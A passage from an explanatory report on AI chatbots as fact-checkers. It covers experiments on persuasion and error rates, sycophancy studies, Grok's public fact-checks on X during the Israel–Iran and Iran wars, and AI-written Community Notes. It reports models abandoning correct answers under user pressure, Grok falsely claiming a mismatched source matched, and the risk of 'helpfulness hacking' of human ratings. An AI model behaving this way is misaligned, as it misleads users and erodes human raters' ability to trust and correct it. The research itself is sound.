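The human fact-checks improved discernment by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in true headlines. This isn't a fair comparison of people and machines, because the human fact-checks gave a clear and correct verdict every time, while ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines. The test of the human fact-checks also took place about a year later.

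Letting people choose when to see a fact-check did not help either. Participants who looked at ChatGPT's answer were more likely to believe a false headline than those who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly judged it false. They may have chosen to see fact-checks for headlines they already believed and then ignored the answers, so this result does not show that the fact-checks misled them.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* tested a live chatbot on headlines less than six months old. Unlike DeVerna and colleagues, the researchers found that the chatbot helped people tell true headlines from false ones. They suggest this is because their chatbot could search the web, the news was recent, and people could ask as many questions as they liked instead of reading a screenshot. But the chatbot's wrong verdicts still swayed people. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but there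 is little sign that people have become better at resisting the ones that remain.

### A friendly manner makes errors more believable

The way a chatbot talks can make people more likely to accept its errors. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list, and the assistant gave a false answer, such as that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

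People found the false answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar think this is because a conversational assistant seems less like a machine, so people worry less that it lacks human judgement.

*Just the Facts*, by contrast, found no clear link between friendly rapport and how far people changed their minds. The two results may be compatible. Participants in *Just the Facts* were defending a theory they already believed, while many people in the health experiment probably had no firm view on their question and so had less reason to examine the answer closely.

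Liao and Sundar also tested three ways to encourage checking. Some people saw an icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and some had to click it before they could continue. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it.

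This result is promising for such buttons, but people who choose to check an answer may already be suspicious of it. Every answer the assistant gave was also false, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking made people better at recognising errors or just more suspicious of the assistant. Ideally, checking a correct answer would increase trust in it.

### How often today's chatbots are wrong

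There is no single error rate for chatbots, because it depends on the questions and on what counts as an error.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six popular chatbots two questions about each story. They worded one question neutrally and the other as if the story were true. One question of the second kind asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had actually shelled.

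On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures. In one such answer, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

NPR also checked how often each tool failed to challenge a false story at all. The chatbots failed less often than search engines, whose first page of links sometimes offered nothing relevant except the false story. The AI summaries above search results failed most often. So someone checking a suspicious story may be better off asking a chatbot than reading a search engine's AI summary.

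Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. The test also didn't measure how often chatbots reject true stories. It included only false ones, so a chatbot could have scored 100% by rejecting everything.

Voting rules are difficult for a different reason. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that they vary between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. A chatbot can find a genuine official deadline and still be wrong because the deadline is for another year or place.

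Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report a test of seven AI services before the American midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained wrong or outdated facts, and about 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance by making them miss a deadline. The error rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

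Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The nonprofit replied that it had compared the answers from that interface with Claude's answers on the web and found them similar.

Across all the election questions in NPR's test, including ones about candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two studies used different questions and standards. Longer answers also have more chances to include an error, even when the main point is right. NPR judged only the gist and central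 facts of each answer, which is closer to what someone checking a rumour needs.

People who use chatbots for political information do not seem to end up misinformed overall. The UK's AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who used a search engine. An average gain can still hide serious mistakes, such as a wrong date that causes someone to miss the voter registration deadline.

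### Can people rely on a chatbot's confidence?

Mistakes would do less harm if chatbots reliably indicated which answers were doubtful. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Some of the questions were nearly impossible, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, to test whether the models would admit they were guessing.

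The researchers scored the models by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower scores are better. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so this method penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 15 models, each scoring 0.103. A human volunteer scored about the same, 0.105, but this was one person with a minute per question, so the score is weak evidence of how people in general would do. Five of the models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating confidence that matched their chance of being right. They often answered correctly, but gave their wrong answers too much confidence.

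Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on reading charts and tables from images. GPT-5.6 stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models in *ConfidenceBench*, stated an average confidence of 97.8% but was right only 84.3% of the time, so a user could not have told from the confidence figures alone which model was more accurate.

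In ordinary conversations, people don't usually see such figures. They have to judge an answer by its tone and presentation, which can mislead them. In the Forum AI study, the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

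### When the user is wrong and the chatbot gives in

A chatbot can also give the right answer and then abandon it because the user disagrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to go along too readily with what the user believes or wants.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models changed their answers to exam questions when the user suggested a different one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, so switching was not always a mistake.

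Opus 5 looks much better here, but it adopted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions that made models less sycophantic also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources. Training a chatbot to resist conspiracy theorists could therefore make it harder for a user with good evidence to correct the chatbot.

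The models gave in about as often when their instructions said the user would never see the answer. This suggests they were not just trying to please the user. Shapira and colleagues think models give too much weight to whatever claims appear in the conversation.

Users can sometimes change a model's answer without giving a reason. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers. When users asserted something false, models abandoned 13–27.5% of their initially correct judgements. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without evidence turned right answers into wrong ones but did not correct wrong ones.

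This makes arguing with a chatbot a poor way to test a correction. The man with the apricot seeds might get it to withdraw a true warning by insisting that his aunt recovered. And if a chatbot wrongly tells a woman her medicine has no known interactions, asking "Are you sure?" probably won't help her.

Asking for evidence may work better. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots usually improve their answer when he asks them to re-examine and summarise the evidence and sources. This is one expert's experience rather than an experiment, but it is plausible because the request prompts the chatbot to look for something new.

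### What a 10% error rate would mean

Suppose people ask a chatbot about 1,000 claims they have doubts about, half of them true and half false. The chatbot is right 90% of the time for both kinds, and each verdict moves the person's belief 10 points towards what the chatbot said.

Suppose an AI issues corrections on 1,000 claims. People move 10 points closer to the truth on 900 of them and 10 points further away on the other 100. The average gain is (900 × 10 − 100 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 8 points per claim. This is a good result overall, but if one of the 100 claims is about a dangerous drug, small gains on hundreds of harmless rumours may not make up for the harm.

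The calculation assumes that right and wrong verdicts are equally persuasive. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, only the unhelpful verdicts clearly changed beliefs, perhaps because many people already disbelieved the false headlines, which left helpful verdicts little to correct. If a right verdict moved people only 5 points and a wrong one moved them 12, the average gain would fall to 3.3 points with no change in the chatbot's accuracy.

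The errors also won't be spread evenly. DeVerna and colleagues describe a "breaking news problem", in which a model has to judge events that are missing from its training data. Web search helps, but only once someone has published reliable information. Research by Morgan Wack, described by NPR, found that AI tools make more errors when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. Those conditions are common just after an attack or early in a war, when Grok has made some of its best-known mistakes on X.

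Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims are about breaking news, and 80 of the 100 errors fall among them.

| Claims | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled topics | 800 | 780 | 20 | 97.5% | 9.5 points |
| Breaking news | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 2 points |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 8 points |

The overall figures are the same as before, but the chatbot is now very accurate on settled topics and not much better than a coin toss on breaking news. If its accuracy on breaking news fell below 50%, people would on average be better off not asking it about recent events.

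The mix of questions can also change from day to day. After an assassination, perhaps half of the claims people ask about will concern breaking news. The same chatbot's accuracy would then fall from 90% to about 79%, which means about 213 wrong verdicts per 1,000 claims instead of 100, and the average gain would drop to 5.75 points. Many of the wrong verdicts would probably repeat the same few mistakes, because many people would be asking about the same event. A company that measured accuracy during an ordinary week could still truthfully advertise 90%.

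## What has Grok's fact-checking on X shown?

Most chatbots answer people in private, so outsiders rarely see how they handle breaking news. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is an exception. Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok in a reply to someone else's post, often asking "@grok is this true?" Grok then answers publicly, usually within about a minute. If the man with the apricot seeds had written about his aunt on X, a stranger could have asked Grok about it, and the answer would have appeared under his post.

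X also has Community Notes, a slower system in which volunteers write notes on posts. X displays a note only if other users with differing views rate it helpful. Because both systems leave public records, researchers can compare how they handle the same posts.

### Who asks, and how good the answers are

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied English-language fact-check requests on X to Grok and to a bot from the AI search company Perplexity in *@Grok Is This True?*. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that the latest version of that study counts 1,555,275 requests between February and September 2025.

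People who asked Grok were more often Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. But supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. So Grok doesn't seem to have attracted Republicans by judging their side's posts leniently.

Renault and colleagues tested the answers by hiring three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Verdicts from Grok-3, which xAI released in early 2025, matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The 1.4-point difference means little in a sample this small.

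This is a good result for Grok, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The professionals disagreed with each other on two posts in five, so the posts were evidently hard to judge, and some of the disagreements may be over whether a post is false or merely misleading. Grok could match their rate of agreement and still make worse mistakes, such as calling a genuine video fake. In an earlier version of the study, Grok's replies on X agreed with fact-checkers less often than xAI's models did when researchers questioned them through the company's developer interface. The replies people see may therefore be worse than the model's rough parity with fact-checkers suggests.

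Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when told the fact-check came from Grok, which didn't happen when they were told it came from Perplexity.

Many people who see Grok's name know not only that the source is an AI but also associate it with Musk and his politics. The result resembles that of DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which linking ChatGPT to the opposing party made its corrections less effective. Grok's corrections, even when accurate, may therefore work worst on the people who most distrust its owner.

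### Half of the doubted posts were true

Wack and Warren wanted to know how often posts that people doubt turn out to be true. They took a 10% random sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", which gave them 47,899 requests. After they excluded deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, 29,294 posts remained. Grok gave a clear verdict of true or false on 19,042 of these, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true".

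Some of Grok's verdicts must be wrong, so the researchers used one of Perplexity's models to check the posts behind 600 of the requests. Where that model reached a verdict, it matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity's verdicts are taken as correct instead, the share of true posts is 50.2%, so Grok's errors in the two directions seem to roughly cancel out. Some people also tag Grok to mock a post rather than to get an answer. When the researchers left out requests that looked insincere, the share rose only to 53.2%.

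By contrast, only 8% of the claims rated by professional fact-checkers at 39 organisations were true, and the share has fallen over time. This is understandable, because fact-checkers choose what to check and a false rumour makes a better story than a true one. But focusing on false claims leaves out people who doubt something true, even though raising belief in true headlines was the main benefit of the human fact-checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. Wack and Warren also cite experiments in which fact-checks and similar measures reduced belief in false claims but also made accurate information seem less credible. Confirming true claims could offset that damage.

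Community Notes cannot display such confirmations. Anyone who writes a note must classify the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and X displays only notes with the first label. Volunteers still wrote 2,981 notes in support of 1,557 of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, perhaps without knowing that X would never display them.

In March 2022, X stopped giving "not misleading" notes the "Helpful" status they needed for display, because raters often said that an accurate post didn't need a note. It later resumed giving these notes some statuses, but not "Helpful". Wack and Warren found the same rule in X's published scoring code, which filters out "not misleading" notes before it makes any note eligible for display, so good ratings can't get one shown. In the sample, 60.6% of the ratings on these notes were "Helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading.

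X says it plans to eventually allow "Helpful" status for notes that confirm a post. Such notes could lend credibility to posts that are accurate but misleading, like the viral story about the doctor who died after a vaccine, so there is some reason for caution. Wack and Warren acknowledge this risk and suggest testing whether displaying confirmations helps. Meanwhile, Grok confirms posts every day without anyone having to approve its answers first.

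### Fast answers that few people see

Grok covers far more of the posts users ask it about than Community Notes does. In Wack and Warren's sample, 3.3% of posts had a displayed note, and 84.4% had no note, displayed or not. The typical displayed note appeared more than seven hours after someone first asked Grok about the post.

A Community Note appears on the post it corrects, while Grok's answer appears among the replies. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months on X. The median answer had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. Only 17.8% of the exchanges were requests to verify something, and the rest included general questions, arguments and jokes.

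| | Grok's answer | Community Note |
|---|---|---|
| Share of doubted posts that received one | at least 83% | 3.3% |
| Typical wait after someone asked Grok | 59 seconds | 7.3 hours |
| Who sees it | typically a few dozen people | people who see the post |
| Can it confirm that a post is true? | yes | no |
| Who approves it first | nobody | other users |

Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8% of the people in their data asked Grok only once. This probably understates how much people rely on Grok, because someone who asked five times may appear only once in a random sample of answers, and because the study covers a period when many people were just trying it out. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that by March 2026, tens of thousands of people were asking Grok to check posts every day.

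Grok's fact-checks can also reach a large total audience even if most get few views. If 1.5 million fact-checks each got the median 44 views, the total would be about 66 million. The real total could be much larger, because the median doesn't reflect how widely the few most-viewed answers spread. Grok has less influence over any one post than a displayed note does, but it gives a verdict on many more posts.

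### Grok in wartime

Israel and Iran went to war in June 2025, three months after Grok's launch on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) identified about 130,000 posts in which Grok discussed the conflict between 12 and 15 June. Nearly half of those posts concerned misinformation and verification.

One AI-generated video of a wrecked airport had more than 6.8 million views. The uploader insisted it was real and invited people to check with Grok. Users tagged Grok 353 times, and it answered 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the answers said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Sometimes Grok confirmed the damage to one person and denied it to another within the same minute.

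Grok's answers improved once the note appeared. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though it still told some people the footage looked real. DFRLab also found that Grok handled one rumour well. A post with more than four million views alleged that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 answers, Grok consistently said it could not verify this.

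The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the wider war that followed lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. Mentions of Grok on X rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million on the first day, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. On 5 March, Musk encouraged people to use Grok to check any post.

The best-documented errors concern a missile strike that killed 160 children and five staff members at a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. When asked about a real video of the aftermath, Grok told some people that it showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and others that it showed a 2021 attack in Kabul. It later told some people, correctly, that the video came from Minab. According to *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), when someone asked for proof of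 the Peshawar claim, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC report whose footage looked nothing like the video. When a user pointed this out, Grok replied that the two matched exactly.

An answer can therefore be wrong even when it links to a respected news organisation. Someone who opened the link could have seen the mistake, but people often don't click, and the link may have reassured those who didn't.

Grok has also mistaken fake footage for real. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) describes an AI-generated video of missiles raining down on Israel. Grok called it real and gave it a date when people asked in English, but linked it to Gaza when they asked in Arabic. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question, so a change of language can change the answer. Mahadevan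 suggests asking what is visible in an image instead of whether it is real.

Accurate news can also mislead Grok. In 2025, it accepted an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv as genuine, partly because CNN and other news organisations were reporting real strikes on Israel. Posts on X may mislead it too. RTÉ notes that while Grok was saying the Minab footage came from Kabul, some people on X were claiming that the school strike had never happened. If Grok picks up a rumour from X and repeats it, people can cite Grok as independent confirmation. ASL19 reports that people often took its wrong answers as confirmation and passed them on.

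A wrong verdict can also hurt someone who told the truth. In August 2025, Grok wrongly identified a news agency's photograph of a malnourished girl in Gaza as one of a child in Yemen in 2018. People publicly accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation for sharing the photograph.

*Incident 1493* in the AI Incident Database reports that Google's Gemini also misidentified a genuine photograph of graves for the Minab victims. Gemini normally answers in private, but Grok's answer appears under the photograph, where other people can read it.

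Journalists and fact-checkers went looking for most of these errors, so we can't use them to estimate how often Grok was wrong. Grok also gave many good answers. ASL19, which runs the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh, reports in *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) that Grok had mentioned the site 560 times, in 17 languages, by 8 April. Some of these answers used Factnameh's work to correct false claims about Minab, so Grok may have shown the site's findings to people who would never have visited it.

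Grok can fail in these ways and still roughly match fact-checkers overall. Only 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's data were about whether an image or video was authentic. Most were about factual claims, which Grok can often look up.

### Does Grok meet the test for an unaccountable arbiter?

Grok can be an arbiter only if many people treat its verdicts as final. Many people do ask for its verdicts, and its fact-checks change what people believe. But two things limit its power to settle a question for everyone. It can give different answers to the same question, as it did with the airport video, so people who want a particular verdict may be able to get it. People on the American left and right also tend to ask different chatbots.

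That sorting makes a single arbiter less likely, but it could give each party its own. So far the chatbots mostly agree. Perplexity's model agreed with about four-fifths of the clear verdicts Wack and Warren gave it to check, so Republicans who ask Grok and Democrats who ask Perplexity will usually get the same verdict on a post. This could change if the companies adjusted their chatbots to suit their users, and xAI has already changed Grok's instructions several times.

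Grok's answers are hard to check because most don't name a source. In Wack and Warren's study, only 30.4% of answers named or linked to one. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. Grok may well have had good sources for many of these answers. Mantzarlis found that it relies on mainstream ones such as Wikipedia and Reuters, even though Musk has disparaged them.

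Public answers are at least easier to contest than private ones, because anyone can reply to them and users can write Community Notes on Grok's posts. But contesting an answer doesn't always get it corrected. In March 2026, Grok misidentified a real video of burning drainage canals in Tehran as footage of a 2017 wildfire in California. Users added notes and posted footage of the wildfire for comparison. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, then told Grok to revise its answer in light of the note, but Grok repeated its mistake. An ordinary user has little chance of getting a wrong answer corrected this way if a senior X executive can't.

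It is also unclear who is accountable for Grok's errors. X did not reply to RTÉ's questions about Grok's mistakes in the war, or to questions about Grok from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, and neither organisation could make it answer. But because Grok made its mistakes in public, journalists could at least ask the company about specific ones, which they could seldom do with mistakes in private chats.

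This evidence suggests that Grok does not determine what most people on X believe, but people have few dependable ways to get its errors fixed. Grok answers quickly and covers a wide range of posts, which is especially useful for true posts that neither fact-checkers nor Community Notes would confirm. These advantages matter less in a war, when a wrong answer given within a minute can spread before anyone has checked the footage.

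### Did Grok drive people away from Community Notes?

Grok could also weaken other ways of checking posts. According to Indicator, a publication about digital deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to estimate what would have happened to Community Notes without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below this estimate. Renault and colleagues also saw a large fall in proposed notes and speculate that people may be using chatbots instead of Community Notes, but they say their data do not show that Grok caused the fall.

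The timing alone can't show it either. Three months is a short period for projecting a trend. If early 2025 was unusually busy, perhaps because Donald Trump returned to the presidency that January, activity might have fallen anyway. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) describes other problems with the program, including difficulty recruiting and keeping writers. A more convincing test would compare groups of users or countries that got Grok at different times.

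Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often people asked Grok about a post and the post's chances of receiving a note request or a helpful note. This is weak evidence that Grok's answers don't replace notes on particular posts. But volunteers could lose interest in the programme as a whole if they think a chatbot is doing their job.

If Grok did drive volunteers away, its own answers might get worse, because it sometimes relies on the notes they write. Its answers about the fake airport video, for example, improved once it had a note to cite.

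After participation in Community Notes fell in 2025, X allowed AI systems to write notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that these systems have supported an 86% growth in the number of displayed notes. But the programme still needs volunteers to rate every note, and they submitted fewer ratings after Grok's launch.

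## Can human raters decide which AI corrections are shown?

Grok replies to people on X without anyone's approval, but the AI systems that write Community Notes need approval from volunteers. X admitted the first of these systems in September 2025. An AI account can propose a note on a post that users have flagged as possibly misleading. Volunteers then rate the note, which is labeled as AI-written. X displays it only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

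Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them. They conclude that AI can do much of the writing as long as only people do the rating. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X, so they were partly defending their own product. If the argument is right, though, an AI could correct millions of people while humans still decided which corrections were shown.

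### How X scores a note

Volunteers rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X's software then tries to predict every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's position × note's position)

The overall mean is how favourable ratings are in general. The rater term is higher for people who rate most notes favourably, so their praise counts for less.

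The two positions are points on an axis that the software calculates from the ratings alone. People who tend to like the same notes end up close together. Li and Bakker (2026) write in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the axis closely matches political leaning, with negative numbers on the left. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive, which raises the predicted rating.

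The note term measures how much people like the note after the formula has allowed for all of this. The software chooses the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with some adjustments. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X's main scoring model requires a note term of at least 0.40 and a note position between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must also pass several other checks.

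Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, every rater is equally generous (so the rater terms are 0), and the two political sides are at −1 and +1. A hundred people rate each of two notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 20 people, average rating 0 | 50 people, average rating 0.65 |
| Right-leaning raters | 80 people, average rating 1 | 50 people, average rating 0.65 |
| Simple average | 0.80 | 0.65 |
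| Note's position | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Displayed? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for people on the right and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for people on the left. For Note B, it gives 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 for everyone. A simple average would have favoured Note A, even though the left rejected it. X's method favours Note B, which both sides moderately liked.

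The number of ratings matters too, because the software shrinks the note term towards zero when there are few. It roughly multiplies the term by k ÷ (k + 9), where k is the number of ratings. With 100 ratings, Note B's term falls from 0.45 to 0.41, which is still high enough for X to display the note. With 20 equally good ratings, it would fall to 0.31, and X would not display the note. Note B needs about 72 ratings to pass.

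An extra "helpful" rating can lower a note's score if it comes from someone on the note's side, because the software may count it as further evidence that the note is partisan.

New ratings can reverse a decision for two weeks after someone writes the note. After that, X locks its status permanently.

### Do raters prefer notes written by AI?

Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker, who also worked on the 2025 paper, ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. A Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, and an OpenAI model decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters to compare them with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts.

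Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two notes got the same rating in 71% of cases. The AI note got the higher rating in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%.

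X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes. Li and Bakker think the AI share was lower mainly because their system started late. It had no access to a post until enough users had flagged it, and the typical AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for a human note. When they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 versus 0.18).

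Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They praised AI notes for good sources more often than human notes, and criticised them as argumentative less often. But among raters who found fault with a note, about the same share called it incorrect whether it was written by AI (24%) or by a human (23%), so the AI's advantage seems to come more from sourcing and tone than from making fewer mistakes. Raters were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the system had corrected a joke or an opinion.

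AI does better in a larger count. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. Volunteers' ratings led to 18.0% of these notes being displayed, compared with 8.9% of human notes. R Street is a free-market think tank and the study includes policy recommendations, but its data are public, so others can repeat the count.

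The comparison overstates AI's advantage because the two groups wrote about different posts. About 17.6% of the human notes said that a post was *not* misleading. X never displays such notes, and AI accounts can't submit them. Without them, the human rate would be about 10.8%, and the AI rate would be two-thirds higher than the human rate instead of double it.

### A few accounts write half the notes

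AI writers quickly became the main source of displayed notes. Mantzarlis (2025) found in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X* that one bot had written 1,143 notes since September, more than twice as many as any other contributor. Indicator reported that AI's share of displayed notes rose from 11% in December to about 18% in early January, and that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

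Indicator described the people behind the bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. One of them, Nathan Young, wrote in *World's First AI Community Note* about an unsuccessful web business and a period of unemployment. He hoped to raise money to start an organisation. R Street notes that X has not published the names of the people who run these accounts.

But the biggest writer belongs to the company behind X and Grok. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by X's team, reports that the company's Community Writer produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. The Community Writer uses Grok models. Because it runs several accounts, some of Indicator's eight bots were probably the company's. The team says the Community Writer has to pass the same tests as outside systems and gets no special access to posts. The team has also published the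 code, so outsiders can at least see how the system works.

Volunteers still rate all of these notes, but whoever runs the bots strongly influences which claims the volunteers see. The table shows what happened to posts in the largest of the Community Writer's four feeds over four weeks in June. A post could enter this feed after a single sign of doubt, such as someone asking Grok whether it was true.

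| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| The post enters the feed | 682,889 |
| A model predicts that a note could succeed | 116,649 |
| The AI drafts a note | 76,787 |
| A draft passes the AI's checks and goes to volunteers | 8,981 |
| Volunteers' ratings get a note displayed | 946 |

Only about one in ten of the posts that reached volunteers ended up with a displayed note. Some of the other notes failed because they got too few ratings or the Community Writer deleted them, not because volunteers rejected them. Software had ruled out almost 99% of the posts before volunteers saw anything. Many of these surely didn't need a note, and people could still write one themselves. But the first model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note, not which false claims do the most harm.

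X's rules also reward AI writers for choosing easy cases. An account with a 10% success rate can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% success rate can submit 500. Success here means displayed notes minus rejected ones, as a share of the total. An owner who wants a bigger quota has good reason to avoid correcting false claims that one party likes, because raters will probably split over the correction.

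People write notes on some posts that the bots miss. Among posts with a displayed note, 30% had no AI proposal, while 42% had only AI proposals. X's team thinks people proposed no notes on the latter because they saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it. They might just as well not have seen the post, or have lost interest in writing notes. R Street found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, which suggests that AI had not driven them away. But its data end in March, before AI notes made up half of all those displayed.

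### Agreement is not accuracy

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and the formula checks whether raters on both political sides approve of it. Neither step establishes that the note is true. A note can pass if it repeats a mistake that both sides share. An accurate note will probably fail if one side dislikes it, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) found that this often leaves misinformation on divisive topics without a displayed correction.

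Displayed notes have a good record on at least one subject, COVID-19 vaccines. In a 2024 study that X's team cites, Matthew Allen and colleagues judged 97% of the vaccine notes they examined to be entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes before X allowed AI writers, and the subject has plenty of authoritative sources.

AI writers could make helpfulness ratings a less reliable sign of accuracy. Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model trained to win good ratings might learn to write notes that are persuasive, neutral in tone and wrong, which they called "helpfulness hacking". By June 2026, the Community Writer was using a version of Grok trained on what people had found helpful. X's team evaluated the system by its ratings, views and speed but did not check whether its displayed notes were accurate, so we don't know whether helpfulness hacking has occurred.

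Li and colleagues suggest having other AIs help raters. One AI would look for weaknesses in a note, another would defend it, and the rater would judge between them. This could expose a misquoted source that a busy volunteer would miss. They admit that these AIs could make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the note. Their proposal would also bring AI into rating, the one step they wanted to reserve for people.

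Some volunteers already rely on AI. In Li and Bakker's data, 2.6% of the human-written notes linked to Grok. We don't know how many raters consult it, but a rater who asks Grok about a note that a Grok model wrote isn't getting an independent opinion. If the note is wrong, Grok could then repeat the error to users, because it sometimes cites Community Notes in its answers, as it did with the fake airport video.

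A note can mislead people even if raters don't approve it. In October 2025, a proposed note wrongly said that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that X never showed the note publicly, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that was later deleted.

### Too few ratings

A safeguard that relies on volunteers works only if enough of them rate notes. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a decision had fewer than 10 ratings, roughly the minimum for a note to be displayed.

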